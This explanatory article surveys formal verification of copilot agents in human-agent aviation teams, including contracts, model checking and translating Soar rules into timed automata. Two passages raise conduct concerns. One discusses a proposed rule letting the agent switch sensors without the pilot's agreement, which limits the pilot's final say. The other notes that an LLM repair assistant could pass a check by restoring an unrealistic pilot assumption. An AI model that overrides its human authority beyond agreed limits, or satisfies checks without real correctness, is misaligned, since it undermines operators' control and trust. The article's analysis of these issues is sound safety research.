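# Using formal verification to find the operating boundaries of intelligent agents in human-agent teams

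## What an operating boundary is and what formal verification can say about it

Formal verification uses mathematical logic to prove or refute statements about everything a system can do, as far as a model describes it. Engineers have long used it on circuits, communication protocols and programs. Researchers now also apply it to human-agent teams, in which at least one person and one software agent share a task and depend on each other's actions. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), a paper on robots that help people dress, traces this work back to early studies of astronauts working with robots. Researchers can use formal verification to find, before deployment, the conditions in which the agent stops being dependable.

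For example, Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) built a copilot agent for an air taxi, described in *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*. The aircraft has three sources of position data: GPS, lidar (which measures distance by laser) and an inertial unit (which tracks motion). GPS becomes unreliable between tall buildings. The agent compares the three positions, and when GPS differs from the other two, it warns the pilot and waits for an answer. If the pilot agrees, the agent switches to another sensor; if the pilot disagrees, it keeps using GPS. The formal description of the team doesn't cover a pilot who is too busy to answer, because it assumes the pilot always answers on the next time step. The paper leaves silent or late pilots to future work.

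Siddhartha Bhattacharyya and another group of colleagues argued in 2018, in work on a copilot agent for takeoffs in which an engine may fail, that trusting an intelligent agent requires understanding its full capabilities, including the boundaries beyond which it is not designed to operate. They proposed using formal verification to find those boundaries while the design can still change. *Verification of Decision Procedures Modeled in Intelligent Agents*, a slide summary of closely related work, also gives trust as the objective and lists understanding the agent's assumptions and limitations as a step towards it. Experiments with people, rather than proofs, are needed to find out whether pilots who know the boundary rely on the agent more wisely.

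Conventional aircraft automation already has an operating boundary. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018) explains that the automation disconnects when it detects a situation beyond its certified capability, such as too many inconsistent sensor readings, and the pilots have to cope. Their example is Air France flight 447, which lost its airspeed data in 2009 when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. Disconnecting is a poor response when there is only one pilot on board, since that pilot may be fighting a cockpit fire. Alves and colleagues therefore want an agent that keeps flying even in conditions for which nobody could certify it. Such an agent would continue past its boundary without a guarantee, so someone has to make sure that it does not enter the uncertified mode unnecessarily.

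### Intended, proved and actual boundary

An operating boundary separates the conditions in which a stated property of the team is sure to hold from those in which it may fail. The term can refer to three different boundaries. The intended boundary is the limit of the conditions in which the designers meant the agent to work. The proved boundary is the limit of the conditions the proof covers. The actual boundary is where the deployed system begins to fail.

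Aviation regulators have so far dealt mostly with intended boundaries. In its March 2024 guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term "operational domain" for the conditions under which a system is specifically designed to function as intended. According to the agency, manufacturers already record such conditions, but less formally than AI-based systems require. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask an applicant where the boundaries of the intended domain lie and what the system should not be used for.

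An example with invented numbers shows how the three lines can differ. Suppose the property is that the air taxi never strays more than 50 metres from its route, and the condition is how long the pilot takes to answer a GPS warning. The designers write a limit of ten seconds into the manual. A proof succeeds for every delay up to eight seconds and fails beyond that. But the model omits a two-second lag on the real aircraft between the agent's command to change sensors and the change itself, so the aircraft starts to stray more than 50 metres once the pilot takes more than six seconds.

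- **Intended against proved (ten and eight seconds).** The manual allows two seconds for which there is no proof. The designers can improve the agent or correct the manual.
- **Proved against actual (eight and six seconds).** The proof is correct about the model and wrong about the aircraft. Bhattacharyya and colleagues met a lag of this sort: their agent kept repeating an operation because its earlier command had not yet taken effect.
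- **Intended against actual (ten and six seconds).** A pilot who answers after seven seconds has followed the manual and still leaves the route.

The proved boundary can also be narrower than the actual one. If the model assumed stronger winds than ever occur, the aircraft might in fact hold its route with delays of twelve seconds, and the proof would be sound but too cautious. People would then use the agent less than they safely could. It is worse for the proved boundary to be wider than the actual one, because the system is then certified for conditions in which it fails.

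Checking the program itself, rather than a separate description of it, can bring the proved boundary closer to the actual one. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends this for agents written in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. A tool called Agent Java PathFinder can examine, off-line, the code that such an agent will later run. This avoids errors in translating between the program and a description, but it doesn't rule out mistakes about the world. For example, the tool can check that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal location, but even if this is proved, the agent may be somewhere else when it believes this.

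### A boundary belongs to a property and to assumptions

An agent has a separate operating boundary for each property. For example, the same copilot may satisfy one property in all weather and another only in calm air. Each boundary also depends on the environment model, which is the set of assumptions about everything outside the agent.

Assumptions can be too weak. Bhattacharyya and colleagues checked their agent together with a small model of the aircraft, which tied altitude to throttle and set thresholds for sensor errors. When they ran the checks without this model, the checker produced failures in which the aircraft stayed at altitude zero on full throttle, or in which faulty sensors recovered before the agent could diagnose them. A boundary based on such runs would rule out conditions because of flights that cannot happen. Assumptions can also be too strong. Assuming that the pilot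 always answers at once, for example, keeps the checker from finding a whole class of failures.

In a team, some of the assumptions concern a person. The main result of the air-taxi study is that the team has the desired properties if both the agent and the human operator meet their requirements. Engineers can work on the agent until it complies, but training and display design can only influence a pilot's behaviour, not guarantee it. Where a proved boundary lies therefore depends directly on whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations, a question that is also on EASA's list.

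### States, properties and a check by hand

A formal model describes a system as a set of states and the transitions between them. A state records everything relevant about the system at one moment, such as which sensor is in use and whether a warning is on the display. A transition is a permitted step from one state to the next, and a run is a sequence of these steps. The agent often sees only part of the state. In *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), a test of language-model agents on aircraft emergencies, the agent can read oil pressure and warnings but cannot query whether the engine is on fire.

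Statements about runs need words for time, and temporal logic supplies them. Three are enough for most of what follows. UPPAAL's *Semantics of the Symbolic Queries*, part of the manual of a widely used checking tool for systems with clocks, defines them in this way:

- "Always p" is true if p holds in every state that the system can reach.
- "Eventually p" is true if every run sooner or later comes to a state in which p holds.
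- "p leads to q" is true if, whenever p holds, every continuation comes to a state in which q holds.

Properties also differ in how they can fail. A safety property rules out something bad, and a liveness property requires something good to happen eventually. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes the distinction exact. If a run violates a safety property, there is an identifiable point after which no continuation can repair the damage. For a liveness property, every finite beginning of a run has at least one continuation that satisfies the property. The paper also proves that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "GPS stays in use until the pilot agrees to change" combines "no change comes before the pilot agrees" (safety) with "the pilot eventually agrees" (liveness).

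A toy version of the air-taxi copilot has four states.

| State | Situation | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise | GPS in use, no warning | Cruise, Warned |
| Warned | GPS in use, warning on the display | Switched, Kept |
| Switched | Pilot has agreed, lidar in use | Switched |
| Kept | Pilot has disagreed, GPS in use | Kept |

We first check the safety property "whenever lidar is in use, the pilot has agreed" by collecting every state reachable from Cruise. The first step adds Warned, the second adds Switched and Kept, and further steps add no new states. Lidar is in use only in Switched, where the pilot has agreed, so the property holds.

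Checking the liveness property "a warning leads to an answer" requires a search in the opposite direction. The search starts with the states in which the pilot has answered, Switched and Kept, and repeatedly adds any state whose next states *all* lie in the set. It adds Warned, which leads only to Switched or Kept, but not Cruise, because the aircraft may stay in Cruise forever. The set stops growing at Warned, Switched and Kept, the states from which an answer is inevitable. Warned is among them, so the property holds. The simpler property "eventually the pilot answers" is false in the same model, because a flight without a warning never needs an answer.

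If the pilot may stay silent, the model needs one more transition, from Warned back to Warned. The search again begins with Switched and Kept, but Warned can no longer join the collection because one of its next states, Warned itself, is outside it. The property therefore fails. The run that shows this, called a counterexample, is Cruise, Warned, Warned, Warned, and so on without end. The safety property about lidar still holds. One of the two guarantees is lost because an assumption about the human changed, even though the agent's rules stayed the same. For "a warning leads to an answer", the boundary lies between pilots who always answer eventually and pilots who may not.

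No test flight could have shown this failure conclusively, because a pilot who has been silent for an hour may still answer in the next minute. Designers of real aircraft will usually want a deadline instead. "The pilot answers within ten seconds" is a safety property, because after ten seconds of silence no later answer can satisfy it.

Model checking does automatically what the last few paragraphs did by hand. *Model Checking*, the 2007 Turing Award lecture by Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis, defines the problem as deciding whether a temporal logic formula f is true at a state s in a finite model M. For "eventually", the algorithm that Clarke and Emerson published in the early 1980s adds states to a collection until it stops changing, as above. If the formula is false, most checkers return a counterexample. Clarke thought it impossible to overestimate the importance of this feature, and noted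 that some people use model checking only for this purpose. Counterexamples also help engineers find boundaries, because each one gives them a concrete condition in which the guarantee fails.

### What a proof adds to testing, and what it costs

A simulation or test examines one run at a time, and someone has to think of that run first. An example in UPPAAL's manual shows how this can mislead. A system moves from a Fault state to a Recover state. After the first recovery, a variable changes, and from the second fault onwards the system can loop forever between Fault and Workaround. A tester who injects only one fault per run will always see a recovery. The checker finds the endless loop because it searches runs regardless of how unlikely or long they are. Similarly, in the 2018 takeoff case, the checker found a counter that could grow without limit while the agent waited. In simulation, some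 event had always occurred first.

Simulation is still useful alongside proof, because the checker takes the environment model as given. Bhattacharyya and colleagues obtained their environment model from the flight simulator X-Plane and also flew their scenarios in it. *Plenty to FRET About* describes a study in which researchers combined model checking with simulation-based testing and physical experiments on a robot that hands parts to a factory worker. This combination seems right, because the checker covers every run that the assumptions allow, while simulation and physical experiments may expose false assumptions.

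The main difficulty is the number of states. For one common temporal logic, the time a check takes grows in proportion to the number of states multiplied by the length of the formula. But a system of n components that run side by side, with m states each, may have mⁿ states, so ten components of ten states make ten billion. Emerson and colleagues put the limit of the plain method, which lists the states one by one, at about a million states. Checkers can handle much larger systems by using compact representations that process large sets of states at once, and by abstraction, which leaves out details that seem inessential. However, a detail that the modeller leaves out may determine where the real system fails, as the missing two seconds in the invented example show.

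*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification for agents built on language models, reports a method that checks workflow graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. Yet none of the studies it includes applies model checking to realistic long tasks, in which a plan may run to hundreds of actions. The air-taxi copilot was easier to check. Bhattacharyya and colleagues ran 50 queries for their two scenarios, and the longest took 140 steps of execution. Model checking also requires skilled work, since someone has to write each property in logic, and the checker covers only the properties that have been written.

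### Soar, the system behind the copilots

The copilots of 2018 and 2021 both run on Soar, a rule-based system for building agents. Researchers call it a cognitive architecture because its structure imitates that of human thought. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) explains that a Soar agent keeps its picture of the present situation, including sensor readings and goals, in a working memory. Some rules respond to the contents of that memory by proposing actions, which Soar calls operators (unrelated to the human operator). Others evaluate the proposals, and others apply the selected action. In the air-taxi copilot, one rule proposes the takeoff action when the aircraft is in the takeoff phase, in vertical flight mode, and with the throttle below 0.9. If the rules cannot settle on an action or carry it out, Soar reaches an impasse and reasons about the problem in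 a separate workspace. Soar can learn in two ways. Chunking turns the reasoning that resolved an impasse into a new rule, so that the same impasse does not recur. Reinforcement learning adjusts numerical preferences between actions according to the rewards that followed them, without changing the conditions of the rules. Explicit rules suit formal verification because each has conditions and effects that a translator can turn into transitions. Regulators are only now turning to agents of this type. In June 2026, EASA (2026) opened for comment a proposal to extend its guidance to symbolic AI, which includes rule-based systems, and to reinforcement learning. For an agent that combines rules with reinforcement learning, a proof covers the rules and preferences the agent had when it was checked, and both kinds of learning can change them afterwards.

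## Describing the team: what the human and the agent may expect of each other

Before checking a human-agent team, someone has to write down what each member must do and may expect of the other. For the air-taxi copilot, Bhattacharyya and colleagues took these duties from Crew Resource Management, the cooperation training that airlines give two-pilot crews. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, 2025) describes the work as part of a NASA project on assured human-machine interfaces, which Collins Aerospace, the Florida Institute of Technology and Soar Technology carried out between February 2021 and March 2023.

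The project adopted two rules from this training. A crew member who passes on information waits for an acknowledgement. The Pilot in Command listens to the rest of the crew but has the final say in every decision. Pilots may well accept a copilot that follows these rules, since Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite a survey in which most pilots agreed that automation should follow the same rules as crews.

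The rules lead fairly directly to requirements. The first rule makes the agent wait for a reply to its GPS warning, and the second means the display must let the pilot reject the warning as well as accept it. In a second scenario, a damaged vehicle blocks the landing pad. The pilot notices this before the agent does and calls off the landing. The agent then works out routes to other sites and presents the best one with its reasons, and the pilot accepts it or asks for alternatives.

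Neogi and colleagues point out that Crew Resource Management also requires crew members to monitor, because a skipped check usually goes unnoticed as long as all is well. In a related project, researchers at Pennsylvania State University simulated a day of 60 drone delivery flights with one degraded battery. None of the monitoring arrangements they tried detected the fault perfectly. The two rules in the air-taxi project apply only after somebody has noticed a problem.

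### Contracts and compositional proof

Engineers write such duties as contracts so that they can reason about them. Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka (2026), in *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions*, give the usual definition in terms of sets. Let M be the set of all behaviours of the whole system, where a behaviour is a complete record of what every part does over time. A contract is a pair (A, G) of subsets of M, the assumption and the guarantee. A component satisfies the contract if each of its behaviours that lies in A also lies in G. The contract requires nothing of behaviours outside A, so replacing G with "G or not A" does not change which components satisfy it. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2023) expresses the same idea in terms of components, requiring an implementation of the contract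 to satisfy G when combined with any environment that meets A. The edge of A is therefore an operating boundary for the property G.

In an example from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, component A assumes an input below 20 and guarantees an output below twice its input. Component B also assumes an input below 20, and guarantees an output below its input plus 15. Suppose A feeds B. With a system input below 10, A's output stays below 20, as B assumes, and B's output stays below 35. With an input of 12, A still meets its contract, but its output may be as high as 23, so B's output is no longer guaranteed. The pair has a boundary at 10, although each component alone works up to 20.

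The air-taxi project used two tools for this kind of reasoning. The Architecture Analysis and Design Language (AADL) is a standard notation for describing an embedded system as components and connections. The Assume Guarantee Reasoning Environment (AGREE) adds a contract to each component and checks whether the contracts are compatible. Bhattacharyya and colleagues included the pilot as a component, alongside the agent, the three position sensors and a sensor that detects weight on the wheels. AGREE treats all of them as black boxes, so at this stage it doesn't matter that the agent consists of Soar rules or that the pilot is a person.

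Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2012), in *Compositional Verification of Architectural Models*, introduced AGREE and proved its method sound. They write a contract as G(H(A) → P). Here G is a logical operator meaning "at every moment", H means "at every moment so far", and P is the guarantee. In words, P must hold now if A has held up to and including now. For a system of n components, the tool makes n + 1 checks:

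- For each component, its assumptions must follow from the assumptions about the whole system and the guarantees of the other components.
- For the system, the desired property must follow from the system's assumptions and all the components' contracts.

If all the checks succeed and every component satisfies its contract, the system has the property. This avoids searching the combined states of all the components in full detail, where the number of states grows very quickly. In an aircraft flight control system, the proof for one layer of the design took about five seconds.

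Mutual promises can fail without either side breaking its contract. Suppose the pilot promises to answer alerts as long as they are correct, and the agent promises correct alerts as long as the pilot answers. If both fail at the first step, each can point to the other's failure. Kanno and colleagues call this problem circularity. AGREE avoids it by induction over time, requiring at least one side in any such pair to rely on the other only up to the previous step. The pilot would then promise to answer now if all alerts up to the previous step were correct. At the first step there are no earlier alerts, so the pilot has to answer. This fulfils the agent's assumption, so the first alert has to be correct, which obliges the pilot to answer at the second step, and so on.

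Kanno and colleagues, who tested their method on a simulated network of tanks, also proved that contracts without this delay are enough exactly when two conditions hold. Each part's specification must allow only behaviour that its neighbours' assumptions permit, and there must be no loop of parts in which each can break the next one's assumption. A pilot and an agent who rely on each other form such a loop unless one of them is unable to break the other's assumption.

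The early version of AGREE also treated all components as running in lockstep, with a one-step delay on each connection. Cofer and colleagues explain that an error in the model corresponds to an error in the real system, but that a successful proof does not rule out errors if the real components do not run in lockstep. Pilots do not act in lockstep with software, so this limitation matters more for a human-agent team than for a set of synchronised flight computers.

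### Three excuses for using an unreliable sensor

In the air-taxi model, the agent counts a sensor as reliable if its position reading is within a horizontal and a vertical threshold of at least one of the other two sensors' readings. The thresholds depend on the height above ground. Because agreement between two sensors is mutual, the agent can never count exactly one sensor as reliable, and three of the nine team properties state this, one for each sensor. But if lidar and the inertial unit drifted in the same direction, the agent would count both as reliable and reject a correct GPS reading. None of the nine properties would exclude this, because they concern the agent's assessment of the sensors, not the aircraft's true position.

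The pilot's contract is short. The pilot answers "agree" or "disagree" about a sensor if, and only if, the agent reported that sensor as unreliable one step earlier. The agent's main guarantee governs the active sensor, the one currently in use:

1. If the agent had no sensor to recommend on the previous step, the active sensor stays the same.
2. If it had one, and the pilot agrees that the active sensor is unreliable, the recommended sensor becomes active.
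3. In all other cases the active sensor stays the same.

AGREE proved all nine team properties from these contracts. Under the most informative one, the team can be using an unreliable sensor only if the pilot disagreed with the agent's assessment, the sensor became unreliable on the current step, or no reliable sensor was available on the previous step.

The proof can be followed by hand. Suppose that GPS is active and unreliable now, and that the second excuse doesn't apply, so GPS was already unreliable one step ago. The agent reported this then. The pilot's contract, which the proof uses only here, requires the pilot to answer now. If the answer is "disagree", the first excuse applies. If it is "agree", the agent must switch to the sensor it recommended, provided it had one. That sensor was reliable when the agent recommended it, so it wasn't GPS, and GPS would no longer be active. Since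 GPS is active, the agent had no recommendation, which means that no reliable sensor was available, and the third excuse applies.

The team still satisfies this property even if a pilot who wrongly disagrees flies on a faulty GPS for the rest of the trip. This follows from giving the pilot the final say, and a designer could exclude it only by giving up that rule.

The proofs assume that the agent and the pilot meet their contracts. Engineers can check the agent's program against its contract, and doing so in this project revealed several errors. They can't check the pilot the same way, because a pilot has no program.

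### Ways to model the human

A contract is one way to represent the human operator. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu review several others in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*.

The simplest approach is to model the machine and its controls and let the human do anything at any time. Researchers have used this mostly to examine displays and buttons. In one study of a medical syringe pump, for example, they checked how a user could get from each of 54 interface states to each of the others. A safety property that holds in such a model holds whatever the user does. But an unrestricted human may also do nothing, or call off every landing, so properties that need the human's cooperation will fail, and the designer will learn little from these failures.

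A task model is more specific. It describes the human's work as a hierarchy of activities, with conditions for starting and finishing each one, down to single actions such as pressing a pedal. Bolton and colleagues give the example of a driver with cruise control who approaches a traffic light. The checker found a way for the car to run a red light. The driver switches on cruise control at the desired speed, accelerates to get ahead of a merging car, and later takes the foot off the accelerator because the light is red. The car slows only to the cruise speed and holds it through the junction. Every action in this sequence belongs to the driver's normal task, so a check that covered only known human errors would have missed it.

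Task models can also include human errors. Bolton and his co-workers developed two methods that generate errors automatically, so that the analyst does not have to guess which ones matter. The first, which they used on a radiation therapy machine, adds basic errors to each action in the task. The second, which they used on a pump that lets patients control their own pain relief, imitates lapses of attention by changing how the human applies the conditions for starting and finishing activities. In both methods the analyst sets a maximum number of errors per run, so a successful proof shows, for example, that a property holds as long as the human makes no more than two errors. This limit is needed partly because the number of states grows quickly with each error allowed. Later researchers have tried instead to compute all the errors a system can tolerate.

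Cognitive models also represent the goals and knowledge behind people's actions. In a model of a cash machine, the user's main goal is to get money, and getting the card back is secondary. The analysis showed that a user could take the cash and leave without the card. Nobody had put this error into the model; it followed from the order of the user's goals. The researchers then changed the design so that the card comes out first, and proved that the error could no longer occur. *Towards the Verification of Human-Robot Teams* (Fisher, Pearce and colleagues, 2005) had earlier proposed a similar approach. It notes that software agents follow well-defined protocols while people do not, and suggests describing astronauts as agents with beliefs and activities in Brahms, a NASA language for modelling work practice. A model checker could then treat the people and the robots in the same way. Cognitive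 models are harder to build than task models, and when Bolton and colleagues wrote their review, no study had compared how well the two scale.

If a property has to hold in every run, allowing more human behaviour in the model can only narrow the proved boundary, which is the set of conditions in which the property is guaranteed. A task model that allows up to two errors includes every behaviour it allows with one, so its boundary can't be wider. A model that puts no restrictions on the human gives the narrowest boundary.

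The air-taxi contract doesn't fit neatly into this order. It constrains when the pilot answers but allows any answer. It therefore covers a pilot who makes a wrong decision about every alert, which a model of correct task performance would exclude, but not a pilot who misses a single alert, which a task model with one error would include. For some properties, the choice of human model makes no difference. For example, "If the pilot disagrees, the active sensor does not change" follows from the agent's guarantee alone, so it holds for any pilot. Designers would benefit from identifying such properties early, because they don't depend on assumptions about how people behave.

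### A pilot who does not answer

*Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the pilot always answers. It uses a newer version of the copilot that also learns when a pilot wants to be warned. The analysis was done with AMASE, an extension of AGREE that lets engineers make a component break its contract on purpose and see which system properties still hold. Engineers normally use such tools for hardware faults, but here the faulty component was the pilot, who gave a neutral response, neither "agree" nor "disagree", while an alert was active.

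Two team requirements failed. One of them states that the pilot responds to alerts, so it fails trivially when the pilot doesn't. Ganeriwala and colleagues remark that designers should reconsider this requirement if they change their assumptions about the pilot. The other was the requirement with the three excuses. AMASE produced a counterexample of two steps, with these values:

| | Step 0 | Step 1 |
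|---|---|---|
| Active sensor | Sensor 1 | Sensor 1 |
| Active sensor reliable now | No | No |
| Active sensor reliable one step earlier | Yes | No |
| Reliable sensor available one step earlier | Yes | Yes |
| Sensor recommended one step earlier | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 |
| Pilot's response | Neutral | Neutral |
| Pilot fault active | No | Yes |
| Requirement holds | Yes | No |

At step 0, sensor 1 has just become unreliable. (The run has no earlier steps, so the tool fills in the "one step earlier" values by convention.) The second excuse applies, so the requirement holds. The pilot has not had time to answer, so silence is not yet a fault. The agent recommends sensor 2. At step 1, the pilot should answer but does not. The agent may switch only if the pilot agrees, so it keeps sensor 1. None of the excuses applies, because the pilot has not disagreed, the sensor did not become unreliable on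 this step, and a reliable alternative was available.

The agent follows its own rule at both steps, yet one missed answer from the pilot is enough to make the team fail. Testing the agent against its requirements would therefore never reveal the problem, because the fault lies in how the duties are divided. *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, a summary by Davis, the project's principal investigator, describes the fault as a delayed response. In a two-step run, a late answer looks the same as no answer. The steps do not correspond to seconds, so a designer can't use the counterexample to determine how long a delay is acceptable.

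In the same work, Ganeriwala and colleagues offer a possible remedy. The agent can switch from the unreliable sensor to a reliable one by itself if the pilot does not respond within five seconds and the error is within the "safety threshold", the range in which the agent always warns the pilot. When they ran the agent without pilot input in the X-Plane flight simulator, it switched sensors when necessary. They do not report a proof for the team with this rule included.

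The automatic switch would probably not repair the counterexample as it stands, because it is meant for errors in the safety range. The sensor errors in that run are of level 1 and level 2, the two intermediate ranges in which the agent learns the pilot's preferences. The switch also contradicts the agent's guarantee from 2021, under which the active sensor stays the same unless the pilot agrees to a change. Designers who want to prove something about the new team would have to rewrite that guarantee and add a fourth exception to the team requirement, for when the alert is less than five seconds old. The switch also limits the principle that the pilot has the final say, because a pilot who disagrees but is too busy to say so will be overruled. This seems reasonable when the position error is large, but it changes the roles in the team.

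*Towards Trustworthy Integration of Generative AI in the MBSE Development Lifecycle* (Tahat, Amundson and colleagues, 2025) presents AGREE-Dog, an assistant that helps engineers make such repairs. It uses language models to explain AGREE's counterexamples and suggest changes, after which AGREE checks the whole model again. In 13 test scenarios with faults injected into a model of a car, the assistant restored a valid model every time with very little human input. The new check ensures that a repair is consistent, but not that its assumptions about people are true. The quickest repair of the air-taxi model would be to restore the assumption that the pilot always answers, and this would pass AGREE's check.

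### Requirements on a person

Bhattacharyya and colleagues accept that nobody can impose a requirement on a human being, and they write "requirements" in quotation marks whenever they mean the pilot's. They explain that these formal statements record what the designers expect of the pilot, which makes it possible to reason about the team. Designers can then compare these expectations with the behaviour of real pilots in a simulator, and the display can enforce some of them. For example, the designers expect the pilot to abort a landing only during the landing phase, so a display could grey out the abort option at all other times.

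This is a good reply for actions the pilot must not take. If the option is greyed out, the pilot can't break the assumption, so the proof no longer depends on training or goodwill. It doesn't work for actions the pilot *must* take. A display can make an alert louder or larger, but it can't make the pilot answer, and the 2025 counterexample concerns a missing answer. For these actions, the only remaining option is to compare the assumption with what real pilots do. Simulator trials can show how often and how quickly pilots answer, but the proof holds only if they answer every time.

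Even the comparison has no established procedure. Neogi and colleagues report that, after the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, aviation authorities asked two committees of the standards body SAE to give more attention to human reactions in safety assessments. Specialists accept that crews do not always react to a failure as designers expect. Manufacturers run their own studies, but the industry has no agreed document on how to validate assumptions about the crew or what evidence is sufficient. Neogi and colleagues add that a safety analysis should not count on a pilot to deal with a failure if the pilot would lack the time, situational awareness or skill to do so.

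Pilots also do useful things that are not in any contract. Neogi and colleagues cite a study of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions played a part in 55% of these incidents, and in over 45% of those cases there was no checklist or procedure. A contract that covers only the pilot's responses to alerts leaves out this ability to improvise. A proof based on that contract is cautious because it doesn't rely on the ability, but it can't show whether a new division of duties would leave the pilot enough time and information to improvise.

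## Translating an agent's rules into a model that can be checked

A contract treats the agent as a black box, but checking whether the agent's program satisfies the contract requires examining its rules. A model checker works on states and transitions and can't take a Soar program as input, so engineers must first translate the rules into that form. Any difference between the rules and their translation can put the proved boundary in the wrong place.

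### A copilot for takeoff

In *Formal Assurance for Cooperative Intelligent Autonomous Agents* (2018), Bhattacharyya, Eskridge and colleagues built an automatic translator and tried it on a copilot agent for a large aircraft such as a Boeing 737. In a two-pilot crew, one pilot flies while the other monitors the takeoff, does secondary tasks and makes callouts, short spoken announcements that confirm one step and start the next. The Soar agent takes the monitoring pilot's role, and a speech program reads its callouts aloud. The human pilot flies the aircraft and remains responsible for it.

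The agent also has to deal with an engine failure on the runway. Before each takeoff, the crew calculates V1, the highest speed at which the pilot can take the first action to stop, such as braking or reducing thrust, and still stop within the planned distance. V1 depends on the aircraft's weight, the length and surface of the runway, the flap setting and the thrust. If the engine fails above V1, the crew continues the takeoff and handles the failure in the air, because an aircraft that begins to stop above that speed will probably run off the end of the runway. If the engine fails between 80 knots and V1, the crew follows a written procedure for abandoning the takeoff, so these speeds are the lower and upper edges of the procedure's intended boundary.

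The team wrote the normal takeoff and engine-failure procedures as 15 Soar rules. They connected the agent to the X-Plane flight simulator and flew many takeoffs, with engine faults at various times. The simulator sent the agent new readings every 200 milliseconds, and the agent executed each rule within 100 milliseconds.

### Timed automata

For the formal check, the team considered several tools and chose Uppaal because it can represent time and display counterexamples. An Uppaal model consists of timed automata. A timed automaton has six parts, (L, l₀, C, A, E, I):

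- L is a set of locations, and l₀ is the location in which the automaton starts.
- C is a set of clocks. Their values are real numbers, and they all advance at the same rate.
- A is a set of actions, through which automata can trigger each other.
- E is a set of edges between locations. Each edge has an action, a guard (a condition that must hold before the automaton can take the edge) and a set of clocks to reset to zero.
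- I gives each location an invariant, a condition on the clocks that must hold for as long as the automaton stays there.

A state is a pair (l, u), where l is the current location and u gives the value of every clock. The automaton can change state in two ways. It can wait for d time units and move from (l, u) to (l, u + d), if the invariant of l holds the whole time. Or it can take an edge whose guard holds, reset the clocks listed on the edge, and arrive in a location whose invariant also holds.

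Suppose a location has the invariant x ≤ 10 and its only outgoing edge has the guard x ≥ 5. If clock x starts at zero, the automaton leaves after five to ten time units. Without the invariant, it could stay there forever, because a guard allows a step but doesn't force it. Uppaal also lets guards and updates refer to ordinary variables, such as airspeed.

### One automaton per rule

The translator splits each Soar rule, whether it proposes or applies an operator, into its conditions and its actions. Soar stores information in a branching structure, whereas Uppaal needs plain variables, so the translator joins the labels along each branch into one long variable name. It then builds a small automaton with two locations, Start and Run:

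1. All the conditions of the rule, joined by "and", become the guard on the edge from Start to Run.
2. The actions of the rule become updates of variables on the same edge.
3. An edge without a guard leads back from Run to Start, so that the rule can fire again.

One of the 15 rules initialises the agent. Its conditions are that the current state has no name and no superstate, which means that Soar has just started. In Uppaal, the guard requires the variables *state_name* and *state_superstate* to be empty, and the update gives the operator the name "initialize". At the start of a run, only this rule's guard holds, and its update then makes other guards true.

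Because a guard does not force a step, the model also needs a scheduler, a separate automaton that drives the others. The scheduler broadcasts the action *Run_Rule*, and the automata whose guards hold respond by firing. It then checks whether the agent has reached its goal. If not, it broadcasts again, which also sends the automata that just fired back to Start.

This reproduces Soar's cycle only roughly. Soar uses preferences to choose between competing operators. The translator supported two of Soar's twelve types of preference, and it dealt with competing rules one after another. If two translated rules proposed different operators on the same broadcast, both would write to the same variable and the later value would replace the earlier one. This may never happen in a checklist, where each step normally has one successor, but it could easily happen in an agent that weighs alternatives.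 The translator also left out arithmetic in the actions of rules, attributes with several values, and learning.

### Four properties and a counter

Checking a takeoff requires an aircraft that gains speed, so the team added an automaton that updates the airspeed at every step. They prepared one model of a normal takeoff and one with an engine failure, and published four properties. "Airspeed alive" is the callout at 80 knots, and "rotate" tells the pilot to raise the nose.

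| | In words | As a formula | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Above 80 knots, the agent applies the "airspeed alive" rule | "Airspeed equals 80" leads to "the operator is the airspeed-alive callout" | Normal |
| R2 | Every run comes to the "airspeed alive" callout | Eventually, the operator is the airspeed-alive callout | Normal |
| R3 | Every run comes to the "rotate" callout | Eventually, the operator is the rotate callout | Normal |
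| R4 | The agent abandons the takeoff if an engine fails below the threshold speed | "Abandon is true" leads to "the rule for the abandon callout runs" | Engine failure |

Uppaal proved R4, but on the normal model it reported an error instead, because a counter had left its permitted range. If nothing changes in a Soar agent's memory, the agent reaches an impasse and sets up a subgoal. A simple checklist doesn't need subgoals, so the designers added the counter, which keeps the memory changing while the agent waits for new data. The counter had no limit, so it went out of range when Uppaal examined a run in which no event came, which the simulator had not done. Bhattacharyya and colleagues concluded that the copilot could, in some respects, time out when nothing happens for a while.

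The team found this limit by accident. None of the four properties mentions the counter, and the error appeared while Uppaal was checking a property about airspeed. The error showed that the copilot can go only so long without an event, a condition nobody had listed. The paper says the team proved the properties on both models, but it doesn't describe fixing the counter. An out-of-range error stops a check before it finishes, so the positive result is clear only for the engine-failure model.

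### Formulas that do not match their wording

As worded, R1 covers all speeds above 80 knots, but its formula applies only when the speed is exactly 80. The agent receives the speed in samples, which can skip that value. If the aircraft gains four knots per second and the agent gets a reading every 200 milliseconds, successive readings are 0.8 knots apart, so the agent might read 79.5 and then 80.3. A "leads to" property requires something only if its first part becomes true, so this run satisfies the formula vacuously, whether or not the agent makes the callout. The same can happen with whole numbers. An aircraft that gains one knot per step passes through 80, but one that gains three knots per step from a standstill goes from 78 to 81.

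If the agent's own rule tested for exactly 80 knots, the copilot could stay silent during a real takeoff and R1 would still hold. R2 requires the callout on every run, so it would reveal the mistake in any model whose speeds skip 80. But R2 would also hold if the copilot made the callout at 30 knots.

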